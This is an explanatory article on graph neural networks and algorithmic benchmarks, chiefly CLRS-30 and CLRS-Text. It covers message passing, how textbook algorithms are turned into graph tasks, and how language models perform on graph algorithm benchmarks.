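# CLRS and other algorithmic tests of what graph neural networks can compute

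## Graph neural networks and the question of what they can compute

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes on a graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). It keeps a vector of numbers for each node, edge or pair of nodes and updates these vectors in steps until they hold an answer. *Message Passing All the Way Up* (Veličković, 2022) lists recommender systems, traffic prediction and drug screening among the uses of GNNs.

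An algorithmic benchmark tests whether a graph neural network can learn to carry out a known procedure, such as sorting a list or finding a shortest path. Researchers train the network on small inputs and then score its answers on larger ones. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these benchmarks, CLRS-30, which uses thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The name comes from the initials of Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook.

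A known algorithm is a useful test for a graph neural network because it supplies unlimited examples and its correct output is not in dispute. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) uses the classic graph algorithms as a controlled setting for studying what networks learn, rather than trying to replace existing solvers. A textbook algorithm will always do its job at least as well as a network that imitates it. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, a first-person essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, concedes this for pure execution and looks for applications elsewhere. It quotes a peer reviewer who was "not sure that this research should even exist".

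### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. On a road map, the towns are nodes and the roads are edges. A node feature is a vector of data attached to a node, such as a mark on the town where a journey starts. An edge weight is a positive number attached to an edge, such as the length of the road. (A neural network's weights are different. They are the numbers adjusted during training.) The neighbours of a node $v$, written $N(v)$, are the nodes that share an edge with it.

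Most GNNs compute by message passing. Write $h_v^{(t)}$ for the vector of node $v$ after $t$ steps, with the node's features as the starting value $h_v^{(0)}$, and $w_{uv}$ for the weight of the edge between $u$ and $v$. One step is then

$$h_v^{(t)} = U\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\, h_u^{(t-1)},\, w_{uv}\big)\Big).$$

The message function $M$ takes the node, one neighbour and the edge between them as input and returns a vector called the message. The aggregation $\bigoplus$ merges the messages from all neighbours by taking their entrywise sum, mean, maximum or minimum, none of which depends on the order of the messages. The update function $U$ combines the merged message with the node's own vector. $M$ and $U$ are usually small neural networks, and training adjusts their weights.

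Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) gave the scheme its name and general form in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, where they used it to predict properties of small molecules. They aggregated messages with a sum and showed that at least eight earlier models were instances of the same scheme. They also added a readout function, which turns the final vectors of all nodes into a single answer about the whole graph.

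Every node uses the same $M$ and $U$, so a network with a fixed number of weights can run on a graph of any size, though its answers may not be accurate at every size. Message passing is also local. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) points out that after $m$ steps a node's vector can depend only on the part of the graph within $m$ hops. A network that stops after four steps therefore cannot add up the length of a path with ten edges.

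### Encode, process, decode

The Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths fits this scheme closely. Each node $v$ holds an estimate $d_v$ of its distance from a chosen source. The source starts at 0 and every other node at infinity. In each round all nodes apply

$$d_v \leftarrow \min\Big(d_v,\ \min_{u \in N(v)} (d_u + w_{uv})\Big).$$

In a graph with an edge of weight 4 from $s$ to $a$, one of weight 1 from $s$ to $b$ and one of weight 2 from $b$ to $a$, the first round from source $s$ gives estimates of 4 at $a$ and 1 at $b$. The second round lowers the estimate at $a$ to 3, the length of the path through $b$. After $k$ rounds the algorithm has found every shortest path that has at most $k$ edges. In GNN terms, $d_u + w_{uv}$ is the message, the inner minimum is the aggregation, and the comparison with the old estimate is the update. Researchers call such a match between a network's parts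 and an algorithm's steps algorithmic alignment.

How many rounds the algorithm needs depends on the graph, and here the usual design of a deep network gets in the way. A stack of layers, each with its own weights, performs a fixed amount of computation, and a much larger input may need more. The common remedy is an arrangement called encode-process-decode, which *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* credits to Hamrick and colleagues. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, wrote it for algorithms as

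$$z_i^{(t)} = f\big(x_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad H^{(t)} = P\big(Z^{(t)}, E^{(t)}\big), \qquad y_i^{(t)} = g\big(z_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t)}\big).$$

The encoder $f$ turns the current input $x_i$ of node $i$, together with the node's previous vector, into a working vector $z_i$. The processor $P$ takes the working vectors of all nodes, $Z$, and the edge features, $E$, and performs one step of message passing to produce the new node vectors $H$. The decoder $g$ then produces this step's output, such as a new distance estimate, parts of which can serve as input to the next step. The processor has the same weights at every step, so it can run for any number of steps. In the 2019 design, a small additional network predicted after each step whether the algorithm had finished. The encoder and decoder were plain linear maps, so the processor did most of the computation. Several algorithms could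 share one processor, each with its own encoder and decoder.

### Three questions about one network

Can a GNN compute shortest paths? The question has three parts, and a yes to one of them does not settle the next.

Expressive power is the set of functions that some setting of the network's weights can represent. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, answer this part with a network of only five weights, here called $p, q, r, b, c$:

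$$h_v = \sigma\Big(r \min_{u \in N(v)} \sigma\big(p\,x_u + q\,w_{uv} + b\big) + c\Big).$$

Here $x_u$ is the current distance estimate at $u$, each node counts as its own neighbour at distance zero, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. With $p = q = r = 1$ and $b = c = 0$, the formula is exactly one round of Bellman-Ford. Changing to $p = q = 2$ and $r = \tfrac12$ gives the same result, as do many other choices of weights.

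Learnability is whether training on a finite sample finds weights that compute the target function. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error on examples, using no information about Bellman-Ford beyond those examples. Nerem and colleagues trained a larger network, with two layers and 64 hidden units in each of its component functions, to perform two rounds of the algorithm on a small set of tiny graphs, mostly simple paths. They trained it once with an ordinary measure of error and once with an added penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. On 200 test graphs, including complete graphs of up to 200 nodes, the relative error was 0.288 without the penalty and 0.006 with it. With the penalty, the trained weights approximated a sparse version of Bellman-Ford. The architecture was the same both times, so expressive power cannot explain the difference.

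Size generalisation means staying correct on inputs larger than any seen in training. A network that had fully learned the shortest-path function would do this, since the function covers graphs of every size. But researchers can test a network on only some graphs, and two networks that agree on all the small ones may disagree on the large ones. Nerem and colleagues tested networks trained with and without the penalty on sparse random graphs of 100 to 1,000 nodes, and found that size alone did little harm to either. Running the networks repeatedly did more harm. When they ran each network three times in a row, to get six rounds of the algorithm, the error at 1,000 nodes was 0.095 without the penalty and 0.004 with it. Longer paths need more rounds, so the unpenalised network would become less accurate as paths get longer.

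For this one algorithm, a theorem also guarantees that the network works on graphs it wasn't trained on. If the five-weight network comes within $\epsilon/20$ of the right answer at every node of eight particular graphs, each a path of one or two edges, then on any graph its result for one round is off by at most a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ plus or minus $\epsilon$. Eight graphs are enough because they cover all the cases that such a simple formula can produce, so a wrong function would give a wrong answer on at least one of them. A second theorem extends the guarantee to deeper networks and more rounds, provided that training gets close to the lowest possible value of an error measure that also counts non-zero weights. Whether training gets that close has to be tested by experiment.

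Without such a guarantee, a perfect fit on small graphs can be misleading. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained 23 copies of a GNN on breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from a source and marks the nodes it has reached. Six copies reproduced every step of the search on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on long chains of densely connected clusters. After a number of correct steps, they marked nodes as reached before the search had reached them. In 99% of the training graphs, no node was more than five hops from the source, so the training data contained very few examples of longer searches.

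### Proofs and scores

There are two established ways to find out what a GNN can do. One is to prove which functions it can represent or which pairs of graphs it can tell apart. For example, message passing on graphs without node or edge features cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. The usual standard of comparison for such results is the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL), which recolours nodes according to their neighbours' colours. The other way is to give the network a task and score its performance.

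Proofs of expressive power don't account for training. Morris, Frasca and colleagues (2024) observe in *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* that most of these proofs also depend on the size of the graph, so a larger graph may need different weights. Test scores cover only the inputs tested, and they can hide how the network got its answers. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) gives evidence that a network can sort a list correctly without faithfully executing the sorting algorithm.

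Wittig and colleagues criticize most research for either reporting benchmark results without guarantees or studying expressive power alone. They consider the shortest-path theorems of Nerem and colleagues a notable exception, though limited to a single algorithm.

### From running programs to CLRS

Work on GNNs as algorithm executors grew out of earlier experiments with networks that read text. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) gave short Python programs to an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. A typical program set a variable to 8584, added 920 to it eight times, added two more constants and printed the result. The network had to produce the answer, 25011, digit by digit. They aimed to evaluate the "expressiveness and the learnability" of LSTMs by experiment, and most of the difficulty turned out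 to be in learnability. Training worked well only with a schedule that mixed easy and hard programs. With that schedule, the network added two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. This figure is generous because the network was given the correct earlier digits before it predicted each new one, and Zaremba and Sutskever expected lower accuracy otherwise. The test programs also matched the length and nesting that training had aimed at, so the experiments did not test size generalisation.

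By 2018, a software demonstration released with *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* could already label the shortest path between two nodes, but researchers usually trained networks to go directly from problem to solution. In 2019, Veličković and colleagues instead trained theirs to imitate each step of breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm, which builds the tree with the lowest total edge weight connecting all nodes by adding one node at a time. They were following the example of human programmers, who work out a procedure on a few small examples and expect it to work for any size. They therefore trained on graphs of only 20 nodes, 100 from each of seven families such as grids, trees and random graphs.

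For shortest paths each node had to name its predecessor, the node before it on the best route from the source. The share of correct final answers depended heavily on the aggregation:

| Aggregation | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.2% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Sum | 80.5% | 52.1% | 37.3% |
| Maximum | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% |

The mean and the maximum perform almost equally well at the training size and differ clearly only on larger graphs. The maximum suits an algorithm that must pick one best neighbour, but its accuracy still kept falling as the graphs grew, to 67.7% at 1,500 nodes. Step-by-step supervision also helped. The same network scored 78.8% at 100 nodes when trained only on final answers.

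On Prim's algorithm with 100 nodes, the network with maximum aggregation chose the correct next node only 41% of the time, yet about 90% of the predecessors in its finished tree were right. The tree alone would not have shown how far the network had strayed from the algorithm's order. The paper warned that accuracy at the last step gives no indication of faithfulness to the original procedure, and left the search for a better single measure to others.

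More studies like these appeared over the next few years, and they tended to generate their own data. They differed in which algorithms they chose, how they presented the input, and how they trained and tested their models. Even for shortest-path lengths, two groups reported different metrics because one represented numbers in binary and the other in floating point. Veličković and colleagues built CLRS-30 in 2022, citing these inconsistencies as their reason. It provides a canonical set of training, validation and test runs for each of its thirty algorithms.

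The first results repeated the 2019 pattern across more algorithms. On inputs of 16 nodes, the size used for training, a message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly all the algorithms. On 64 nodes it averaged 45%, and the best of the five designs tested reached 51%. *FloydNet* (2026) reported more than 95% on most of the thirty algorithms.

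## How a textbook algorithm becomes a graph-learning task

Textbooks present algorithms as pseudocode for human readers. Before a graph neural network can train on an algorithm, somebody has to choose which objects will be the nodes, which variables to record during a run, and which of those variables count as the answer. CLRS-30 applies one set of rules to these choices for all thirty of its algorithms, and those rules excluded many other algorithms.

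### From 94 candidates to 30

Veličković and colleagues found 94 algorithms and data structures of interest in *Introduction to Algorithms*, and removed candidates on four grounds.

The benchmark excludes NP-hard tasks, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem), because it needs reliable answers for large inputs and nobody knows a fast exact algorithm for any such task. Another reason is that earlier work suggests no sampler running in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the input size) can model an NP-hard problem accurately unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP coincide, which most computer scientists doubt. The benchmark also excludes approximation algorithms for these tasks.

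The CLRS benchmark excludes tasks with numerical outputs because their scores would depend on how a neural network represents numbers. This rules out most number-theoretic algorithms, linear programming and maximum flow, the problem of finding how much can pass through a graph from one node to another. Maximum flow could be included in another form. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, its value equals the capacity of the smallest cut separating the two nodes, so a neural network could instead predict which side of that cut each node lies on.

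Standalone data structures, such as stacks and hash tables, do not define suitable tasks because most of their operations update an internal state and return no answer. Data structures appear only as parts of algorithms, such as the heap in heapsort.

CLRS leaves out algorithms that allocate new memory because it is unclear how to represent that memory. Merge sort, for example, copies parts of a list into new arrays before merging them. A designer could give the network blank nodes at the start or let it create nodes during the run, and Veličković and colleagues saw no obvious reason to prefer either. The rule covers any memory not attached directly to the input objects, so it also excludes Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a walk that uses every edge once, and string matching with finite automata.

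Thirty algorithms in eight families remained:

| Family | Algorithms | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort | The ascending order of a list |
| Searching | Minimum, binary search, quickselect | One element or place in a list |
| Divide and conquer | Maximum subarray (Kadane's variant) | The stretch of a list with the largest sum |
| Greedy | Activity selection, task scheduling | A good selection or schedule of jobs |
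| Dynamic programming | Matrix chain multiplication, longest common subsequence, optimal binary search tree | The best combination of solutions to smaller problems |
| Graphs | Depth-first search, breadth-first search, topological sorting, articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components, Kruskal, Prim, Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra, shortest paths in directed acyclic graphs, Floyd-Warshall | Paths, trees, orderings and connected parts |
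| Strings | Naïve matching, Knuth-Morris-Pratt | The place where a short string occurs in a long one |
| Geometry | Segment intersection, Graham scan, Jarvis' march | Whether two segments cross, or the outline of a set of points |

Twelve of the thirty algorithms in CLRS-30 already work on graphs, and the other eighteen need some translation into graph form. All thirty solve problems that have fast exact solutions, and their answers are choices rather than quantities, so a high average on the benchmark is no evidence that a network can solve hard optimisation problems or do arithmetic.

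### Stages, locations and types

The CLRS library implements each algorithm by following the textbook's pseudocode as closely as possible, and records selected variables as the algorithm runs. Veličković and colleagues call each recorded variable a probe. A probe has a stage, a location, a type and a set of values. An algorithm's spec is its list of probes without the values, and it stays the same for every run.

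The stage is input, hint or output. Inputs and outputs have one value per run. Hints are the algorithm's intermediate states, so they form a time series. A network can train on them as extra targets.

A variable's location is the nodes, the edges or the whole graph. With $n$ nodes and $f$ numbers per item, a node variable fills an array of size $n \times f$, an edge variable one of size $n \times n \times f$, and a graph variable one of size $f$. "Edge" here means any pair of nodes, whether or not the input graph joins them.

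Storing values on pairs of nodes lets CLRS-30 include algorithms that fill in a table. One example is matrix chain multiplication, which finds the order for multiplying a row of matrices that takes the fewest operations. For matrices of sizes $10 \times 30$, $30 \times 5$ and $5 \times 60$, multiplying the first two first takes 1,500 operations and the remaining product takes 3,000, for a total of 4,500. Starting with the last two would take 27,000 in total. The algorithm records the minimum number of operations for every stretch of the row, and CLRS-30 stores the number for the stretch from matrix $i$ to matrix $j$ on the pair $(i, j)$. The algorithm needs a whole table of working memory, but it passes the memory rule because the pairs exist from the start.

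The type determines how the network encodes or predicts a variable, and which loss (the measure of error that training reduces) suits it:

| Type | What it holds | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|
| `scalar` | A floating-point number | Mean squared error |
| `categorical` | One of $K$ fixed classes | Cross-entropy |
| `mask` | Yes or no | Binary cross-entropy |
| `mask_one` | A mark on exactly one node | Cross-entropy over the nodes |
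| `pointer` | The name of one node, for each item | Cross-entropy over the nodes, for each item |

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct option. For a pointer, the network computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every node $j$ that node $i$ might name, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad L_i = -\ln p_{i,\pi(i)},$$

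where $\pi(i)$ is the correct node. If the correct node has probability 0.7, the loss is about 0.36. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30. A `mask_one` variable makes one such choice for the whole graph, while a node pointer makes one for every node. Because the network scores pairs, it can train on pointers among 16 nodes and answer with pointers among 64.

Scalars never appear at the output stage, since the selection rules exclude numerical answers. They do appear among the inputs and hints.

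Every algorithm also has a scalar input called the position feature, which assigns the nodes, in order, evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. In a sorting or string task, this number gives each item's place in the sequence. In a graph task the order is arbitrary, but the library uses it to break ties. When an algorithm could explore any of several nodes next, the library makes it take the one with the smallest position, so each input has a single recorded run and answer. The numbers also make every node identifiable, which affects what message passing can express.

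A trajectory omits some lines of the pseudocode. A program finding the smallest number in a list checks the items one by one, but a neural network on parallel hardware can process them all at once. When the order of a loop's iterations did not matter, Veličković and colleagues usually recorded only the loop's result. They also tried to make each hint predictable from the previous one with a single step of message passing. The training target is therefore a parallel version of the textbook algorithm, with fewer and larger steps.

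### Bellman-Ford on four nodes

Take a graph with nodes $s$, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and undirected edges $s$–$a$ of weight 0.2, $s$–$b$ of weight 0.9, $a$–$b$ of weight 0.3 and $b$–$c$ of weight 0.4. The source is $s$. The library's spec for Bellman-Ford has eight fields:

| Field | Stage | Location | Type | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pos` | Input | Node | `scalar` | Evenly spaced numbers, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |
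| `s` | Input | Node | `mask_one` | 1 at $s$, 0 elsewhere |
| `A` | Input | Edge | `scalar` | The edge weights |
| `adj` | Input | Edge | `mask` | Which pairs have an edge |
| `pi_h` | Hint | Node | `pointer` | The current predecessor of each node |
| `d` | Hint | Node | `scalar` | The current distance of each node |
| `msk` | Hint | Node | `mask` | Whether the algorithm has reached the node |
| `pi` | Output | Node | `pointer` | The final predecessor of each node |

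With the nodes in the order $s, a, b, c$, the weights form the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.3 & 0 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A zero in this matrix means that there is no edge, not that there is an edge of weight zero. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) avoids very small weights in one experiment because zero has this special meaning and a network's behaviour near zero can be unpredictable.

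Each round applies the Bellman-Ford update to all nodes at once, using only the distances from the round before. Whenever the route through a neighbour is shorter than a node's current route, that neighbour becomes the node's predecessor. The next table gives each node's distance, then its predecessor. By convention, the source is its own predecessor. A dash marks a node the algorithm has not reached. Such a node has an `msk` of 0 instead of an infinite distance, and its other two hint fields hold placeholders.

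| Round | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, $s$ | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0, $s$ | 0.2, $s$ | 0.9, $s$ | – |
| 2 | 0, $s$ | 0.2, $s$ | 0.5, $a$ | 1.3, $b$ |
| 3 | 0, $s$ | 0.2, $s$ | 0.5, $a$ | 0.9, $b$ |

In round 1, $a$ and $b$ get distances of 0.2 and 0.9 directly from the source. In round 2, $b$'s distance falls to $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$ by the shorter route through $a$. Node $c$ gets its first distance in the same round, but the update uses $b$'s distance from round 1, so the result is $0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3$. In round 3, $b$'s new distance lowers $c$'s to $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$. A fourth round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

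The rows of the table are the hints. The output is the last set of pointers: $s$ to $s$, $a$ to $s$, $b$ to $a$, and $c$ to $b$. When the library batches several runs, it pads their hints to the length of the longest run. Veličković and colleagues supply the true length of each run in a separate field so that training can ignore the padding.

A conventional program could find all the final distances in this example in a single pass if it processed the edges one at a time in the order $s$–$a$, $s$–$b$, $a$–$b$, $b$–$c$ and used each new distance immediately. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), a study of algorithm learning through reinforcement learning, notes that CLRS-30 uses the parallel version. The parallel version needs three rounds here because the shortest path to $c$ has three edges.

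### Why the answer is a set of pointers

In shortest-path problems, CLRS-30 models predict predecessors instead of the usual distances because a pointer is either right or wrong, while the score of a predicted distance depends on the number format and on how much error the scorer tolerates. The distances remain in the trajectory as hints, which can guide training but don't count toward the final score. Veličković and colleagues had already supervised both quantities at every step in their 2019 experiments.

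Little information is lost, because anyone who has the pointers and the edge weights can recover the distances. The path to $c$ runs back through $b$ and $a$ to $s$, and its weights add up to $0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9$. The network does not have to do this addition accurately.

The pointers are also less sensitive to the scale of the input. Halving every weight in the example would halve the distances, to 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45, but leave every pointer in place. Mirjanić and colleagues list this scaling among the changes that preserve a run of Bellman-Ford, and point out that adding a constant to every edge weight does not. Adding 0.5 to each weight here would give the direct route to $b$ a length of 1.4 and the route through $a$ a length of 1.5, so $b$ would point to $s$ instead of $a$.

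Pointers can be right even when distances are wrong. Node $c$ already has its correct predecessor after round 2, when its distance is still 1.3. A much cruder rule, in which every node except the source points along its lightest edge, would also get this whole graph right, with $a$ pointing to $s$, $b$ to $a$, and $c$ to $b$. Mirjanić and colleagues compared a trained network with a faulty algorithm of this kind, which compares single edge weights instead of whole distances. On random graphs, the network's final pointers matched Bellman-Ford's much better than the faulty algorithm's, so it had learned more than the shortcut. A benchmark that checks only final pointers needs inputs on which the two rules give different pointers.

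More than one set of pointers may be correct. Suppose the edge $s$–$b$ had weight 0.5 instead of 0.9. The direct route to $b$ and the route through $a$ would then be equally short. CLRS-30 would record only $s$ as the predecessor of $b$, and a network that answered $a$ would be marked wrong even though its path is also correct. The position feature lets the network learn the tie-breaking rule, but the network then has to learn a convention of the benchmark as well as the shortest-path problem.

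Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, changed the training target to avoid this. They ran Bellman-Ford 20 times on each graph with random tie-breaking and counted how often each node was another's predecessor. The network learned to predict these frequencies, and a sampling procedure then drew complete sets of pointers from its predictions. A sampled answer counted as valid if it gave a shortest path to every node. The two sampling methods tested gave valid answers 90% and 92% of the time on graphs of 16 nodes, and 54% and 40% of the time on graphs of 64.

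The same method worked badly for depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it can before turning back. An unweighted graph usually has many valid depth-first traversals, and a valid predecessor for one node may be incompatible with a valid predecessor for another. Even samples drawn from the true frequencies, without a network, were mostly invalid on graphs with 16 nodes. Using a single recorded answer avoids that problem but rejects other correct answers.

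*Tackling GNARLy Problems* keeps pointers as the answer format but accepts any set whose path lengths match those of a reference solution. In the example with the tie, either predecessor of $b$ would pass. This check suits shortest paths because adding up weights is enough to verify an answer. Depth-first search has no equally simple check, so Kujawa and colleagues had to design a verification algorithm for it.

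### Sorting a list as if it were a graph

A list has no edges, so CLRS-30 has to build a graph from it. For insertion sort on $[5, 2, 4, 3, 1]$, each number becomes a node, with its value as a scalar input and its place in the list as a position feature. Each node points to the item before it, and the first item points to itself. Sorting changes these pointers and leaves the values in place, because swapping values between nodes would require the network to predict numbers.

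Insertion sort takes the items from left to right and puts each one into its proper place among those it has already handled. The trajectory is:

| Item inserted | List | Pointers from each item to its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5→5, 2→5, 4→2, 3→4, 1→3 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 5→2, 2→2, 4→5, 3→4, 1→3 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 5→4, 2→2, 4→2, 3→5, 1→3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 5→4, 2→2, 4→3, 3→2, 1→5 |
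| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5→4, 2→1, 4→3, 3→2, 1→1 |

Two more hints of type `mask_one` mark the item the algorithm is inserting and the slot where it belongs. The network's output is the last row of pointers, not the sorted list, though a short program could follow the pointers and print the list.

The translation leaves out some of the algorithm. In the textbook version, an item moves left one place at a time until it reaches its slot. Sorting this list takes eight such moves, which the trajectory compresses into four insertions. Veličković and colleagues justify this by noting that a GNN can compare an item with all relevant positions in one step. The network therefore has to imitate a sequence of insertions, without the comparisons and shifts that make up most of the work in an ordinary program.

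The format also adds computation. The items of a list have no natural neighbours, and any item may have to move next to any other. The standard networks in the 2022 paper connect every node to every node, so one step involves 25 messages for five items and 4,096 for 64. Because each node chooses its predecessor separately, the pointer format alone does not guarantee a valid ordering. For example, nodes 2 and 3 could both point to node 1, which no ordering allows.

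The four sorting algorithms in CLRS-30 (insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort) produce identical outputs for the same list and differ only in their hints. Without hints, the training data would not show which of the four a network was supposed to learn.

Other algorithm families need similar adjustments. In the string-matching task, a search for "ab" in "aab" becomes a graph of five nodes, one for each character of both strings. A binary flag shows which string a character belongs to, and pointers link each character to the one before it. Hints mark the start of the current candidate match and the characters under comparison.

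### CLRS-Text

Language models read and write sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a list is a more natural input for them than a graph. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (Markeeva et al., 2024) converts the trajectories of all thirty algorithms into text. For insertion sort, the prompt contains the algorithm's name and the list $[5\ 2\ 4\ 3\ 1]$. The model has to write the list as it stands after each insertion, beginning with $[2\ 5\ 4\ 3\ 1]$, and then the sorted result. It therefore writes out the numbers in order, which the graph version was designed to avoid.

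To save space, CLRS-Text prints only one variable of the trajectory, the one that becomes the output. Information about edges grows with the square of the number of nodes and would soon fill a small model's context window. For Bellman-Ford, this rule keeps the pointers and drops the distances. In the four-node example, rounds 2 and 3 would look identical in text, because only the distance of $c$ changes between them. Markeeva and colleagues accept such repetitions because they show the model how many steps the task needs. Segment intersection has no printed trajectory, because it takes a constant number of operations, with no sequence of steps leading to the output.

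They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters, on all thirty algorithms together. A second version used randomised positional embeddings, a way of numbering tokens that had helped earlier models handle longer inputs. They tested both versions on problem sizes up to 64, as far as the model's context allowed, with five new sets of 125 examples at each size. An answer counted only if the final array matched the correct one exactly. They didn't let either version run code, because textbook algorithms are widely available on GitHub and a model could reproduce a program.

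The trained models barely extrapolated beyond the largest sizes in their training data. Randomised embeddings helped, but the benefit faded quickly on longer inputs. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger general-purpose model given two worked examples and no special training, did worse than the trained Gemma models. Markeeva and colleagues contrast these results with graph networks, which generalise to inputs four times the training size. They suspect that the language models generalise less well because they write one token at a time, while a GNN can predict many parts of an answer at once.

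That contrast is probably overstated, because the two kinds of model were scored differently. CLRS-30 usually gives credit for each correct pointer, while CLRS-Text requires the whole array to be right. If a graph network had a 92% chance of getting each of 64 pointers right, and its errors were independent, it would get all 64 right only about 0.5% of the time. The difference in scoring cannot explain the sharp drop in the text results at larger sizes, because those results all use the same measure.

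### Language models on larger graphs

Later benchmarks tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, introduced GrAlgoBench, which has nine tasks on 2,700 graphs of 8 to 160 nodes. The graphs are taken from real networks, such as city streets, flight routes and Wikipedia links. Unlike CLRS-30, GrAlgoBench allows numerical answers. The answer to its minimum-spanning-tree task, for example, is the tree's total weight, so one wrong edge or an addition error can make the answer wrong even if the rest of the solution is correct.

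Accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B solved 87% of the problems with 31 to 50 nodes, 59% of those with 81 to 120, and 47% of those with 121 to 160, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. Zhang and colleagues examined the wrong answers and found that the model had seldom chosen an unsuitable algorithm. On tasks that require searching the graph, such as finding all nodes within a given number of steps, 35.3% of its errors were in execution and 5.5% were in the choice of algorithm. Frequent execution errors included updating the current state incorrectly and skipping items. CLRS hints record this kind of information about an algorithm's progress.

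Larger graphs also mean longer prompts, and part of the decline comes from the difficulty of reading them. Zhang and colleagues kept graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened only the node names. On one task, finding the connected triple of nodes with the largest total weight, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 100% with 4,000 tokens to 22% with 64,000. A graph network doesn't have this difficulty because it receives the edges as an array.

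The way the text presents a graph may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found similar accuracy with edge lists, adjacency lists, tables and numbered nodes. *GTA* (2026), which tested eight language models on 24 graph problems, found that accuracy depended strongly on the representation, and that the best one varied with the model and the graph's density, size and shape. The effect was weaker in the strongest reasoning models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

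Most of the difficulty with the classic tasks disappears when a model may write and run a program. The next table compares the two conditions on GrAlgoBench's largest graphs, again counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right:

| Task, 121–160 nodes | Qwen3-32B, text / code | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text / code | GPT5-mini, text / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest triangle | 60.0% / 92.0% | 86.7% / 90.0% | 86.7% / 99.0% |
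| Nodes within $k$ steps | 36.0% / 96.7% | 43.3% / 100% | 26.7% / 100% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 0% / 88.0% | 0% / 92.0% | 0% / 100% |

None of the three models could carry out a minimum spanning tree algorithm in text at this size, although all three could evidently produce a correct one. Newer models have since overtaken them, so their scores of zero do not show a limit of language models in general.

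Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went up to 10,000 nodes. Their benchmark, GraphGym, has 202 tasks, many of which combine two to four simpler problems. They tested models in text, with code and the graph in the prompt, and with code that loads the graph from a file. The share of exactly correct answers, averaged over six model families, was:

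| Nodes | Text | Code, graph in prompt | Code, graph in file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| 100 | 38.8% | 52.3% | 74.3% |
| 1,000 | 19.8% | 23.1% | 71.4% |
| 10,000 | 10.4% | 14.2% | 46.3% |

Writing code helps little on large graphs if the model still has to copy the graph from its prompt. When the graph is in a file, accuracy hardly changes up to 1,000 nodes, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the drop on larger graphs to programs that ran out of time or memory. The averages include fairly small models, with as few as seven billion parameters. OpenAI's o4-mini did better than average in text, but its accuracy still fell from 83.5% at 10 nodes to 20.2% at 10,000.

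Wang and colleagues also trained four standard GNN designs on 70 of the tasks, with a separate network for each task. The GNNs averaged 45.5%, compared with 39.3% for language models answering in text and 61.1% for language models using code. All 70 tasks have a single value as the answer, and CLRS-30 excludes that kind of output for many graph problems. The GNN average is therefore a poor guide to how networks trained on CLRS trajectories would compare with language models.

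## Intermediate steps as supervision, and whether networks follow them

Veličković and colleagues considered hints, the recorded intermediate steps of an algorithm, fundamental to progress in the field, but later researchers reached good scores without them. Others examined trained networks and found computations that differ from these steps.

### Why the benchmark records steps

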